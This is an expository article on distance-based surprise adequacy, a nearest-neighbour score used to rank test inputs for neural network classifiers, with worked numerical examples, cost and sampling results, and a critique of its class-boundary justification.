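# Distance-based surprise adequacy: nearest-neighbour distance to class activations as a measure of how surprising a test input is

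## Background: why testers measure surprise against the training data

Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) is a score for test inputs to a neural network classifier. It is high when the network's internal response to an input lies far from its responses to training examples of the predicted class, relative to the gap between that class and the others. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) proposed it together with a second score in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, and presented both at the International Conference on Software Engineering in 2019. In software testing, a set of tests is adequate if it has a good chance of exposing faults. Much of the case for DSA began as criticism of earlier attempts to apply that idea to neural networks.

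### From pixels to probabilities

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, a neural network might take a photograph, as a list of pixel values, and classify it as a cat, dog or horse. The network processes these values through layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of numbers from the previous layer and applies a simple fixed function to it, and the result is the neuron's activation. A training algorithm adjusts the weights using many examples labelled with their correct class, called the training data, until the network classifies most of them correctly.

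The last layer yields one raw score per class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that a class *i* with score *z*ᵢ receives the probability

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ).

Softmax converts scores of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and horse into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The predicted class is cat because it has the highest probability, and that probability, 0.67, is the softmax confidence.

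Softmax confidence is a natural starting point for finding doubtful predictions because it needs no extra computation, but it has the known weakness that the probabilities must add up to 1 over the listed classes. An animal classifier therefore labels even a photograph of a traffic sign as some animal, and may do so with high confidence. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which the confidence of neural networks proved unreliable, and argues that a short vector of output probabilities holds rather little information about whether the prediction is wrong.

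The layers before the output hold much more information than the output itself. An input's activation trace is the vector of activations that an ordered set of neurons produces when the network runs on that input. Kim and colleagues counted 320 neurons in a five-layer network for handwritten digits and 2,208 in a twelve-layer network for small photographs of objects, so a complete trace has hundreds or thousands of entries where the output has ten. A tester may also restrict the trace to a single layer. Activations resemble the values of variables in ordinary software halfway through a function's execution. Kim and colleagues assume that a complete trace captures the network's whole behaviour on an input, which is fairly safe because the output is itself a function of the last hidden layer. Every score in this family also depends on the much stronger assumption that the distance between two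 traces reflects the differences that matter to a tester.

Distance here usually means Euclidean distance, which is straight-line distance extended to many dimensions. In a network with two neurons, for example, a test input with the trace (1, 2) is at distance 1 from a training input with the trace (1, 3) and at distance 5 from one with the trace (4, 6). If these are the only training inputs, the first is the test input's nearest neighbour. Some methods use the *k*-th nearest neighbour instead, which for *k* = 2 is the training input at distance 5.

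### Cheap inputs and expensive labels

A camera on a test car produces images all day, but people have to label them with the correct answers before a tester can check the network's predictions. Several people often label each input so that one annotator's mistake isn't taken as correct, and in fields such as medical diagnosis the annotators must be specialists.

Kim, Feldt and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy*, roughly estimated the cost of labelling. They worked with Hyundai on a network that assigns every pixel of a road scene to a class such as lane, road marker or vehicle. Hyundai's own costs were confidential, so they used the public rates of a Google labelling service, 0.85 to 0.87 US dollars per labelled segment. A typical image held five to ten segments and was labelled by three workers, giving 15 to 30 paid units per image. At 24 images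 per second, labelling one second of video would cost roughly 300 to 600 dollars. They reported saving up to half of the labelling cost, with little loss of accuracy in the evaluation, by using a surprise score to choose which images could go unlabelled. That score was related to DSA but was not DSA itself.

A tester with a large unlabelled pool therefore has to decide which inputs to pay to label. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, distinguishes between prioritisation, which orders the whole pool, selection, which picks a subset to label, and minimisation, which shrinks a test set while trying to keep its effectiveness. The tester also has to decide when to stop labelling. In *AdaStop*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose stopping once the estimated rate of fault discovery falls below *c*/*v*, where *c* is the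 cost of a label and *v* is the value of finding a fault. If a label costs 1 dollar and a fault is worth 20, the tester stops when the estimated rate falls below one fault per twenty labels. Across several datasets and selection methods, they found 65–84% of the faults with 9–31% of the labelling budget. Gains of that size are possible only if faults are unevenly spread through the labelling order, so a good ranking score is useful.

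The second decision concerns the test set as a whole. A tester who labels a thousand photographs of the same cat learns little about how the network will handle dogs. Testers therefore want variety, and they commonly add it by altering inputs or bringing in inputs from other sources. An adversarial input is an ordinary input plus a small perturbation computed to make the network err. For example, a few faint pixel changes can make the network classify a handwritten 3 as an 8, though any person would still read it as a 3. A corrupted input has the kind of damage that cameras and weather cause, such as blur, noise or poor light. An out-of-distribution input comes from a different source than the training data, like the traffic sign given to the animal classifier. The perturbed 3 and a blurred photograph of a cat still have a correct answer among the network's classes, but the traffic sign does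 not, so a tester who pays to label it learns only that it did not belong in the pool.

### Counting activated neurons

Programmers have long used code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests execute, as a rough measure of whether their tests are varied enough. A line that no test reaches may hide a bug. This measure doesn't work for neural networks, because their decisions depend on learned weights, while the surrounding code runs in much the same way for every input. In *Machine Learning Testing*, Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) cite a study in which a single randomly chosen input achieved 100% code coverage.

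That study, by Pei and colleagues in 2017, proposed neuron coverage as a replacement. This measure treats neurons like lines of code. A neuron is covered if at least one test input pushes its activation above a chosen threshold, say 0.5, and neuron coverage is the share of all neurons that are covered. If 400 of 1,000 neurons pass the threshold during testing, coverage is 40%.

One problem with neuron coverage is that it soon stops rising much as inputs are added. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites an experiment in which 25 random inputs brought coverage close to 100%. Coverage was much lower on the digit network of Kim and colleagues, but it still barely rose with new inputs. The 10,000 standard test images covered 42.73% of the neurons. Adding 1,000 adversarial images left that figure unchanged, and adding 5,000 from five different attacks raised it only to 45.45%.

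Their main objection, though, was that such counts reveal little about any single input. One photograph may activate more neurons above the threshold than another simply because of what it depicts, and it is not clear why that should make it the better test. The problem is clearer in a refinement called *k*-multisection neuron coverage, which divides each neuron's range of activations during training into *k* equal sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. A single input gives each neuron one activation, so it reaches at most one section per neuron and its coverage is at most 1/*k*. With *k* = 1,000, the value the three researchers used, a dull image and an instructive one both score 0.1% if all their activations fall within the training range. An input scores lower if some of its activations fall outside that range, but the score does not reflect how far outside they fall, which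 is what a tester would want to know.

In *Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Deep Learning System Testing*, the longer journal version of their work, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2023) added the more basic objection that it is hard to say what a tester gains by covering one more neuron. A programmer can read a line of code and say what it does, but nobody can do this for an individual neuron in a network of realistic size.

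Later experiments have mostly found that coverage counts are poor at finding errors. A 2019 study reviewed by Guo and colleagues found no significant correlation, on natural inputs, between coverage of this kind and the rate of misclassification. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested a range of coverage criteria on transformer language models and found that erroneous inputs added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with harmless noise. They conclude that the extra coverage comes largely from the inputs being new, whether or not the network gets them wrong. Most of the criteria did respond to simple diversity in the test set, so the counts still have some use.

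### Novelty relative to the training data

Kim and colleagues accepted testers' old belief that varied tests find more faults, but they argued that variety should be measured against the training data because a network is more likely to fail on inputs unlike those it was trained on. They also argued that a measure should use the actual values of activations, which are continuous, instead of only whether they exceed a threshold. They defined surprise as how far the network's activations on an input differ from its activations on the training data. Surprise describes a single input, which the neuron counts could not do, and computing it requires no label.

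For a classifier, they narrowed the comparison to training inputs of the predicted class. For example, a network may mistake a handwritten 4 with a closed top for a 9. Its activation trace may lie close to those of many training 4s, so it would look ordinary compared with the whole training set. Comparing it with only the training 9s can show that it is unusual for a 9.

Their criterion is that a good test input should be "sufficiently but not overtly surprising". If inputs are not surprising enough, the tester spends money on cases the network handles easily. If they are too surprising, the effort goes to cases that would rarely occur in use, such as their traffic sign example. *Testing Deep Learning Models* (2022) restates the criterion as choosing inputs that are surprising but still within the expected data distribution. This advice is sensible, but it does not specify how much surprise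 is too much, and surprise has no natural maximum.

The paper offered two ways to measure surprise. Likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA) estimates the density of training traces around the test input's trace and takes the negative logarithm of that density, so an input in a sparse region scores high. Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) uses nearest neighbours. It divides the distance from the test input to the closest training input of the predicted class by the distance from that training input to the closest one of any other class. To measure surprise coverage for a whole set of tests, the range from zero to a chosen ceiling is split into a fixed number of equal intervals, and coverage is the share of intervals that contain the surprise of at least one input. The paper doesn't define "overtly", so the ceiling serves as the limit, and the researchers picked it by hand. For LSA they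 set it at 2,000 on the digit network and 100 on the object network, which suggests that a raw LSA value means little outside the network that produced it. For DSA they used 2 on both.

Researchers disagree about how useful surprise coverage is for judging a test set. Guo and colleagues describe a 2024 study that compared test sets of equal size with different proportions of adversarial inputs. Surprise coverage rose with the number of errors, while neuron counts did not, but it had little connection with the number of classes in the set, even though it is meant to measure diversity. Li and colleagues cite studies that found no correlation between fault detection and either neuron coverage or surprise, and they consider scores computed from output probabilities a better guide. Kim and Yoo have themselves become more cautious about linking coverage to diversity. In *Revisiting "Revisiting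 Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026), a critique of a rival criterion, they and their colleagues argue that the two cannot be equated.

The surprise of individual inputs has proved the more useful quantity. In *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021) list among its uses finding inputs that the training data did not represent well enough and choosing examples for retraining. These uses require a score that ranks inputs well, which is usually measured by AUC-ROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC-ROC is the probability that the score places a random positive case, such as an adversarial image, above a random negative one, such as an unaltered image. If two adversarial images have surprise scores of 0.9 and 0.5, and two unaltered images have 0.6 and 0.2, the adversarial image scores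 higher in three of the four adversarial-unaltered pairs, so the AUC-ROC is 0.75. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and guessing would give 0.5.

A value below 0.5 means that the score ranks the cases the wrong way round more often than not. Kim and colleagues got an AUC-ROC of about 0.38 when they used LSA from the last hidden layer of the digit network to detect images made with the Carlini and Wagner attack, which searches for very small perturbations that still fool the network. By that measure, the adversarial images tended to be less surprising than the originals.

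## How distance-based surprise adequacy is defined and computed

Computing the DSA of a test input takes seven steps:

1. Run the network on every training input, and record each one's activation trace and predicted class. This step happens only once per network.
2. Run the network on the test input, and record its trace and predicted class.
3. Among the training inputs with the same predicted class, find the one whose trace is nearest to that of the test input. This is the reference point.
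4. Measure dist_a, the distance from the test input to the reference point.
5. Among the training inputs with any other predicted class, find the one nearest to the reference point.
6. Measure dist_b, the distance from the reference point to that neighbour.
7. Divide dist_a by dist_b.

In symbols, let α(*x*) be the activation trace of an input *x* and D(*x*) the class that the network predicts for it. Write *r* for the reference point and *s* for its nearest neighbour in another class. Then

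*r* = argmin ‖α(*x*) − α(*t*)‖ over training inputs *t* with D(*t*) = D(*x*),

*s* = argmin ‖α(*r*) − α(*t*)‖ over training inputs *t* with D(*t*) ≠ D(*x*),

DSA(*x*) = dist_a / dist_b = ‖α(*x*) − α(*r*)‖ / ‖α(*r*) − α(*s*)‖.

The double bars stand for Euclidean length, and argmin picks out the training input that makes the distance smallest.

The second search starts from the reference point, not the test input, so once the reference point is known, the test input's position has no further effect on dist_b. Kim and colleagues wanted to compare an input's distance from its own class with the known gap between that class and the others. They acknowledged that there were several ways to formalise this, chose the ratio because it was simple, and left more complicated formulas to later work. No theory singles out this formula, so it has to be justified by experiment.

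The neurons chosen for the trace affect how well the score detects altered inputs. For networks with loops, which process a sequence step by step, Kim and colleagues suggest unrolling the loop up to a fixed number of steps.

Because of step 1, a tester also cannot compute DSA without the network's training data, which may be unavailable when the model comes from an outside supplier. *ADEPT* (2026), a testing framework that offers DSA alongside neuron coverage and several newer measures, has users supply a training dataset when the chosen measure requires one.

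### Five inputs in the plane

Suppose the trace consists of only two neurons, so every input is a point in the plane. The training set has four inputs. The network assigns those at (0, 0) and (1, 0) to class 1 and those at (5, 0) and (6, 0) to class 2. It assigns all five test inputs, A to E, to class 1.

| Test input | Trace | Reference point | dist_a | dist_b | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.5, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 4 | 0.125 |
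| B | (3, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| C | (4.5, 0) | (1, 0) | 3.5 | 4 | 0.875 |
| D | (1, 10) | (1, 0) | 10 | 4 | 2.5 |
| E | (−7, 0) | (0, 0) | 7 | 5 | 1.4 |

The first four test inputs share the reference point (1, 0). Its nearest neighbour in class 2 is (5, 0), so dist_b is 4 for all of them and their scores differ only through dist_a. E lies on the far side of class 1, where the closest training input is (0, 0). The distance from that point to (5, 0) is 5, so E's dist_b is 5.

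From least to most surprising, the order is A, B, C, E, D. C is most of the way across the gap and only 0.5 from a training input of class 2, but the calculation doesn't use that distance. D and E score higher than C although they are far from both classes, which fits poorly with Kim and colleagues' view that the ratio gives a sense of closeness to the class boundary.

### Predicted classes and true labels

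Summaries of DSA often refer to the nearest training input "of the same class", which could mean the class the network predicts or the correct label. The original formula uses the predicted class for both the training inputs and the test input, as do Weiss and colleagues.

The two readings give the same score if the network classifies all its training inputs correctly, but they can differ sharply if it does not. Suppose the training set above has a fifth input at (2, 0), which the network assigns to class 1 although its true label is class 2. Under the original definition, this input becomes the reference point for B, so dist_a is 1, dist_b is 3, and the DSA of B is 0.33. If a tester sorts the training inputs by true label instead, the reference point for B is still (1, 0), and dist_a is 2. The new input then counts as a member of class 2 at distance 1 from the reference point, so dist_b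 is 1 and the DSA is 2, six times as high.

Sorting the training inputs by prediction fits the aim of the score, which is to measure how far a test input departs from the network's behaviour on its training data, including its mistakes. It also means that the training inputs need no labels. The drawback is that a test input close to a misclassified training input gets a low score, even though the network may well repeat the mistake. This should matter little for a digit classifier with a test accuracy above 99%. It may matter more for a network like the one Kim and colleagues used in their journal version for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, where test accuracy was 50.54%. Training accuracy is usually higher than test accuracy, though, so the number of misclassified training inputs could be much smaller than that figure suggests.

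DSA is undefined if the network assigns no training input to the class it predicts for a test input, because there is then no reference point.

### The scale of the score

The lowest possible DSA is 0, which occurs when the test input has the same trace as a training input of its predicted class. Every training input scores 0 against the full training set because it is its own nearest neighbour. To find out what scores are normal for training data, a tester has to leave each input out of the set before scoring it.

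The score has no upper limit. Moving D from (1, 10) to (1, 100) raises its score from 2.5 to 25. The score can also be high because the denominator is small, which happens when the reference point lies very close to a training input of another class. The denominator can't be zero if the trace contains a whole layer through which all the information passes, since two inputs with identical values in that layer would get the same prediction.

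With a ceiling of 2 and four equal intervals, the five test inputs above would give a surprise coverage of 75%. A and B fall in the first interval, C in the second and E in the third. The fourth is empty, and D is above the ceiling. Intervals are much finer in practice: Kim and colleagues used 1,000, and the 10,000 standard test images for their digit network covered 46% of them.

DSA is a ratio of two distances, so it has no unit, and multiplying every activation by ten would not change it. This may be why its ceilings vary so little between networks. In the journal version, they ranged from 2 to 3.2 across four image classifiers, while those for LSA ranged from 400 to 3,200.

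The ratio does change if only some of the activations grow. Multiplying the second neuron's activation by ten would move D to (1, 100) and raise its DSA to 25, without changing the other four scores. Such a change need not affect the network's predictions. Many networks use rectified linear neurons, which output zero if their weighted sum is negative and the sum itself otherwise. Multiplying such a neuron's sum by ten therefore multiplies its output by ten, and dividing its outgoing weights by ten cancels the effect on later layers. As a result, DSA can rate different inputs as surprising for two networks that classify all inputs identically.

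The score also jumps where the reference point changes. In the example, an input at (0.49, 0) is nearest to (0, 0) and has a DSA of 0.49/5, or 0.098. An input at (0.51, 0) is nearest to (1, 0) and has a DSA of 0.49/4, or about 0.123. The second score is a quarter higher, even though the inputs are almost identical and equally far from their reference points. Neighbouring reference points in a large training set may often have similar gaps, but the definition doesn't guarantee this.

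### Why the score needs classes

Some networks predict a number instead of a class, such as a driving network that takes a camera image and outputs a steering angle. These networks have no "other class" from which to measure dist_b, so steps 5 to 7 can't be carried out.

Kim and colleagues argue that using dist_a alone wouldn't solve the problem. Without class boundaries, an input can be some way from another training input and still lie in a crowded part of the activation space, so the distance doesn't guarantee that the input is surprising. A tester could treat bins of angles, such as left, straight and right, as classes, but dist_b would then depend on where the tester put the bin boundaries. Kim and colleagues applied only LSA to their two driving networks.

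DSA can be computed for any classifier, including those whose inputs are not images. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, computed it for a network that labels film reviews as positive or negative. With two classes, the search for dist_b covers all the training inputs that the network assigns to the other class.

### Running time

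For each test input, the first search compares the input with all training inputs of its predicted class, and the second compares the reference point with all training inputs of the other classes. Together they compute one distance per training input, so the total number of distances is the number of test inputs times the number of training inputs.

MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, so comparing every test image with every training image would require 600 million distances. Each distance also takes longer to compute when the traces are longer. Weiss and Tonella used traces of 1,600 neurons for MNIST, so the full computation would involve squaring and adding nearly a trillion differences. Storing the training traces is more manageable, at about 384 megabytes with four bytes per activation.

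A program could avoid much of this work by storing dist_b for each reference point and reusing it, because the second search depends only on the reference point. With ten classes of equal size, the first search covers a tenth of the training set and the second covers the rest, so reuse could eliminate up to 90% of the comparisons. However, computing dist_b in advance for every MNIST training image would take about 1.6 billion distance calculations, which reduces the total work only if the tester has several test sets the size of MNIST's to score.

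Weiss and colleagues instead rewrote the original program without changing its results. The original ran the network twice on each input, once for the prediction and once for the activations. They merged the two runs, replaced loops over single inputs with operations on whole arrays, and processed several batches in parallel. On the 10,000 MNIST test images, the time to compute DSA fell from 4 minutes 44 seconds to 13 seconds on a laptop, and from 2 minutes 12 seconds to 4 seconds on a desktop.

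Array operations alone cut the time to about 25 seconds on both machines, and parallel processing reduced it further. On the desktop, the final version was 33 times as fast as the original and also faster than LSA, which took 12 seconds. Weiss and colleagues made each measurement only once and left out the preparation in step 1, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but the speedup is almost certainly large. It matters most when a program computes surprise repeatedly, such as when searching for new test inputs with high scores.

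The faster program uses more memory because it holds the differences between many pairs of traces at once. Weiss and Tonella calculate that, with 60,000 training inputs and 1,600 neurons, eight parallel threads handling 32 test inputs each could need more than 98 gigabytes at their peak. They reworked the batching to make memory use steadier.

Even so, DSA remained slow in their experiments. On the same task, ordering an MNIST test set, DSA took 1,060 seconds on average, while DeepGini, a score that uses only the network's output probabilities, took about one second. The DSA time can't be compared directly with the 4 or 13 seconds of the earlier study, because the code and the experimental set-up had changed. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026), which timed 15 ways of choosing test inputs, also lists DSA and LSA among the computationally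 demanding ones, because both must compute and store traces for the entire training set.

### Sampling the training set

The simplest way to reduce the work further is to use fewer training inputs. Suppose the tester in the example discards the training input at (1, 0). All five test inputs then have (0, 0) as their reference point, and dist_b is 5 for all five. The scores of A to E become 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 2.01 and 1.4. Four of the five scores have changed, and A's has more than doubled, but the order is the same as before, which is enough for a tester who only wants to know which inputs to examine first.

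Weiss and colleagues expected each additional training input to add less and less to the quality of the score, and compared three ways of choosing which to keep:

- Uniform sampling picks training inputs at random. On average it preserves the distribution of the traces, and it takes almost no time.
- Unsurprising-first sampling keeps the inputs with the lowest LSA in each predicted class. It is meant to remove noise, since a single stray training input can make every test input near it look familiar.
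- Neighbour-free sampling removes near-duplicates. It keeps a subset in which no two inputs of the same predicted class are closer than a chosen distance ε.

The third method discards near-duplicates on the reasoning that they add almost no information. If every discarded input lies within ε of one that remains, dist_a can grow by at most ε. Weiss and colleagues conclude that DSA should also change only slightly, but that doesn't strictly follow, because the new reference point may lie on the opposite side of the test input from the old one, where the distance to the nearest other class could be much larger or smaller. The tester must also find by trial and error an ε that gives the desired sample size. In the worst case, selection takes time proportional to the square of the training set size, although it runs only once per network.

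Weiss and colleagues tested the three sampling methods on MNIST with 100 separately trained networks, measuring how well DSA distinguished altered images from unaltered ones. With a third of the training data, the AUC-ROC for adversarial images fell by less than 1% under uniform and neighbour-free sampling and by less than 2% under unsurprising-first sampling. All three methods did well on corrupted images, with uniform sampling slightly ahead. On this evidence, uniform random sampling is the sensible default. However, as Weiss and colleagues point out, MNIST is small and unusually clean, so it contained little noise for a noise-removing method to filter out.

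In their journal version, Kim and colleagues tested uniform sampling on MNIST, CIFAR-100, SVHN (house numbers from street photographs) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). They used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how much sampling changed the order of the test inputs. This correlation is 1 if two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. The results for DSA, averaged over 20 random samples, were as follows.

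| Dataset | Seconds, all training data | Seconds, 10% sample | Correlation, 10% sample | Correlation, 30% sample | Correlation, 50% sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 494 | 44 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| SVHN | 1,805 | 135 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | 432 | 42 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-100 | 333 | 39 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

Kim and colleagues report that using a 10% sample of the training inputs gives values closely correlated with those from the full set, and is about five times as fast. That speedup is an average over DSA, LSA and a third surprise score. DSA alone ran 8.6 to 13.4 times as fast, because nearly all its computation consists of comparisons with training inputs.

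DSA also lost more accuracy than LSA on the three datasets where both scores could be computed from a 10% sample, where LSA's correlations were 0.94 to 0.98. This is probably because LSA adds up contributions from many training inputs, whereas DSA depends on just two, and a 10% sample will usually leave out at least one of them. A correlation of 0.80, as on CIFAR-10, still allows a good deal of reordering. It covers the whole ranking, so it doesn't show how many of the most surprising inputs, which a tester would label first, stay near the top.

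The two studies are compatible even though the loss looks smaller in the first, because AUC-ROC depends only on how altered images rank against unaltered ones. Sampling can reorder the images within each group, which lowers the rank correlation without changing AUC-ROC.

Neither study shows whether DSA is practical for very large training sets. Kim and colleagues ran a sampling experiment on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, but only for LSA and the third score. Both took more than four hours with the full training set. Around 70% of that time was spent running the network to collect the traces, a step DSA would also need. DSA would then have to compute 64 billion distances between 50,000 test images and 1.28 million training images, over 100 times as many as for MNIST. Sampling reduces this number in proportion, but it still grows with the size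 of the training set.

### Cheaper distances and substitutes

A tester can also shorten the traces by leaving out neurons whose activations hardly vary over the training data, since these contribute little to any distance. When Kim and colleagues removed 58 of 128 neurons from the traces for one layer of the MNIST network, the AUC-ROC of DSA changed by less than 0.4 percentage points for each of five adversarial attacks. A similar cut on CIFAR-10 lowered the AUC-ROC by 3.7 points for the Carlini and Wagner attack and raised it by 1.9 for another.

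Another saving comes from rearranging the formula for Euclidean distance. For two traces *q* and *t*,

‖*q* − *t*‖² = ‖*q*‖² + ‖*t*‖² − 2 *q*·*t*,

where *q*·*t* is the sum of the products of their entries. For A and its reference point, this gives 2.25 + 1 − 3 = 0.25, whose square root is the dist_a of 0.5 found earlier. A program can compute the squared lengths once and obtain all the products by matrix multiplication, which modern processors do very quickly. *Exact and Approximate Range Queries in Ball Mapper* (2026) describes how FAISS, a software library for searching large collections of vectors, uses this identity. It makes each distance cheaper without reducing the number of distances. For DSA it could also ease the memory problem, because the program would no longer have to hold a 1,600-entry difference for every pair of inputs. The products for 256 test inputs and 60,000 training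 inputs would fit in about 61 megabytes.

Approximate search skips most of the comparisons. One common type of index sorts the stored vectors into clusters and examines only those close to the query, so it can miss the true nearest neighbour. *Fast and Scalable Gene Embedding Search* (2025) reports that such an index cut the search time for vectors representing gene fragments from 7.7 to 0.3 seconds, while the share of correct top matches fell from 36.2% to 32.7%. The effect on DSA is harder to predict, because a missed neighbour in the first search can only make dist_a too large, but the wrong reference point can make dist_b either too large or too small. Published tests of approximate search on DSA seem to be lacking, so a tester would have to check the ranking against an exact one on a small sample.

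Kim and colleagues themselves recommend a different score for general use, Mahalanobis distance-based surprise adequacy (MDSA), the third in their sampling study. MDSA measures how far a trace lies from the average training trace of the predicted class, giving less weight to directions in which the training traces vary widely. After computing the averages and the variation, the program no longer needs the individual training inputs. On MNIST, MDSA took 8 seconds and DSA took 494.

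Although MDSA is faster to compute than DSA, the two do not always rank inputs similarly. Their rank correlation was 0.71 to 0.85 on three of the datasets but only 0.23 on CIFAR-10. DSA computed from a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training data correlated much more closely with full DSA, at 0.80.

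## The class-boundary argument and its objections

When Kim and colleagues introduced DSA, they gave a reason for expecting it to pick out useful tests. It has three steps:

1. Inputs closer to a class boundary are more surprising, and add more to the diversity of a test set.
2. The ratio of dist_a to dist_b gives a sense of how close an input is to the class boundary.
3. An input with a high DSA is therefore a valuable test.

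They state the first step as an assumption and illustrate the second with a drawing of two clusters of training traces and two new inputs, both of which the network assigns to the same cluster. They judge the input with the larger ratio to be more surprising because it lies farther from its own class relative to the gap between the clusters. However, an input can move away from its own class in any direction, and only some directions lead towards another class.

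Kim and colleagues repeat the argument almost word for word in their journal version, and other researchers have kept the boundary interpretation. *MetaSel* (2025), which proposes a way to choose tests for networks adapted from existing ones, describes DSA as prioritizing inputs near decision boundaries.

*Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems* (2019) describes inputs as more surprising if they are closer to other classes and farther from their own. It doesn't make clear whether the distance to the other class is measured from the test input or from the reference point. The difference is large for some inputs. Input C in the earlier example has a DSA of 0.875, but dividing its dist_a by d_other, the distance from C itself to the nearest training input of another class, gives 7.

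### Two kinds of boundary

"Class boundary" here can mean either the network's decision boundary or the nearest-neighbour boundary. The decision boundary is the set of points where the predicted class changes, and its position depends on the network's weights. The nearest-neighbour boundary is the set of points equally far from the nearest training input of the predicted class and the nearest one of another class. Its position depends on where the training traces lie and how the network classifies them.

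DSA uses traces and predictions, but not the weights that turn a trace into a prediction, so it can locate the decision boundary only roughly. The network gives the reference point and its nearest neighbour in another class different predictions. If the trace covers a whole layer through which all the information passes, the prediction must change somewhere on the straight line between them. The decision boundary therefore passes within dist_b of the reference point, but it could cross the line anywhere.

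In the earlier example, the training inputs of class 1 are at (0, 0) and (1, 0), and those of class 2 are at (5, 0) and (6, 0). The nearest-neighbour boundary is the vertical line halfway between (1, 0) and (5, 0), where the first neuron's activation is 3. Suppose the network predicts class 2 whenever that activation exceeds 4.8. This rule fits all the predictions in the example. The five test inputs compare as follows.

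| Test input | DSA | d_other | Distance to nearest-neighbour boundary | Distance to decision boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1.5, 0) | 0.125 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| B (3, 0) | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 1.8 |
| C (4.5, 0) | 0.875 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| D (1, 10) | 2.5 | 10.8 | 2 | 3.8 |
| E (−7, 0) | 1.4 | 12 | 10 | 11.8 |

C lies between the two boundaries. Its nearest training input belongs to class 2, yet the network assigns it to class 1.

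D and E have the highest DSA of the five, although they are the farthest from both boundaries. The argument works better for A, B and C, which lie on the line from class 1 to class 2, because DSA is higher for the ones nearer the decision boundary. In this example, the ratio tracks closeness to the decision boundary only inside the gap between the classes.

An input with a low DSA can also be close to the decision boundary. If the network switched to class 2 at 1.6 instead of 4.8, A would be 0.1 from the decision boundary, but its DSA would still be 0.125 because the training inputs would keep their classes. Some of the alternative scores discussed later measure the distance to the decision boundary directly.

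### What a low score guarantees

DSA does not use d_other, but dist_a and dist_b limit the values d_other can take. This follows from the triangle inequality, the rule that the direct route between two points is never longer than a route through a third.

The upper limit follows from the triangle inequality. The test input is dist_a from the reference point, which is dist_b from its nearest neighbour in another class, so the nearest training input of another class is at most dist_a + dist_b from the test input.

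For the lower limit, start at the reference point, go to the test input, and continue to the training input of another class that is nearest to the test input. The length of this route is dist_a + d_other. It can't be shorter than dist_b, which is the shortest distance from the reference point to any training input of another class. Rearranging this and combining it with the upper limit gives

dist_b − dist_a ≤ d_other ≤ dist_b + dist_a.

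A, B and C are at the lower limit because they lie directly between the reference point and class 2. E is at the upper limit, 5 + 7 = 12, because it lies directly on the other side of the reference point.

Now suppose that the DSA is below 1/2, so that dist_a is less than half of dist_b. Then

d_other ≥ dist_b − dist_a > dist_b/2 > dist_a.

When the DSA is below 1/2, every training input of another class is farther from the test input than the reference point is, so the test input's nearest training neighbour has the predicted class.

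The same limit gives a minimum score on the nearest-neighbour boundary. There d_other equals dist_a, so dist_b − dist_a ≤ dist_a. So dist_b is at most twice dist_a, and the DSA is at least 1/2. B has this minimum score because it is halfway between the reference point and class 2. The DSA has no maximum on this boundary. An input at (3, 10), which is also on it, has a DSA of √104/4, or about 2.55.

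The guarantee means that a classifier copying the class of the nearest training trace would agree with the network on every input with a DSA below 1/2. Both could still be wrong, because a test input close to a misclassified training input also gets a low score.

The guarantee also excludes a fair number of ordinary inputs. In Kim and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the 10,000 standard test images reached 66.2% of the 1,000 equal intervals between 0 and 2, or 662 intervals. At most 250 of these lie below 1/2, and each image falls into only one interval, so at least 412 images scored above 1/2. By the same reasoning, at least 162 scored above 1, meaning they were farther from their reference point than that point was from another class. The true numbers could be much higher because many images can share an interval.

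### What a high score can mean

The converse of the guarantee fails. E has a DSA of 1.4, but its nearest training input belongs to the predicted class, and class 2 is 71% farther away. Moving E directly away from class 2, to (−100, 0), would raise its DSA to 20. A high DSA can therefore mean that an input is close to another class or that it is far from all the training data.

Someone defending the boundary argument could fall back on a weaker claim about proportions. Dividing the upper limit by dist_a gives

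d_other / dist_a ≤ 1 + 1/DSA.

If an input has a DSA of 10, for example, the nearest training input of another class is at most 10% farther from it than the reference point is. An input with a very high DSA is therefore never much closer, in relative terms, to its own class than to the nearest other class. If E were at (−100, 0), it would be 100 from class 1 and 105 from class 2, so its position would give little reason to prefer class 1.

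The score does have this property, but it is a different kind of closeness from the one in the original argument. An image halfway between a cat and a dog is a borderline case, while a traffic sign may be about equally far from both classes without being one. The training data give little support for the network's prediction on either image, so a high score may be a good reason to doubt both predictions. But the tester would respond to the two images differently, perhaps by adding cats and dogs similar to the first to the training set and removing the second from the pool.

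### When one training input decides the score

DSA depends on only two training inputs, so a single unusual one can change it drastically. This can happen, for example, when the reference point lies beside a training input of another class. That neighbour could be an ambiguous image, or an ordinary member of the reference point's class that the network misclassifies.

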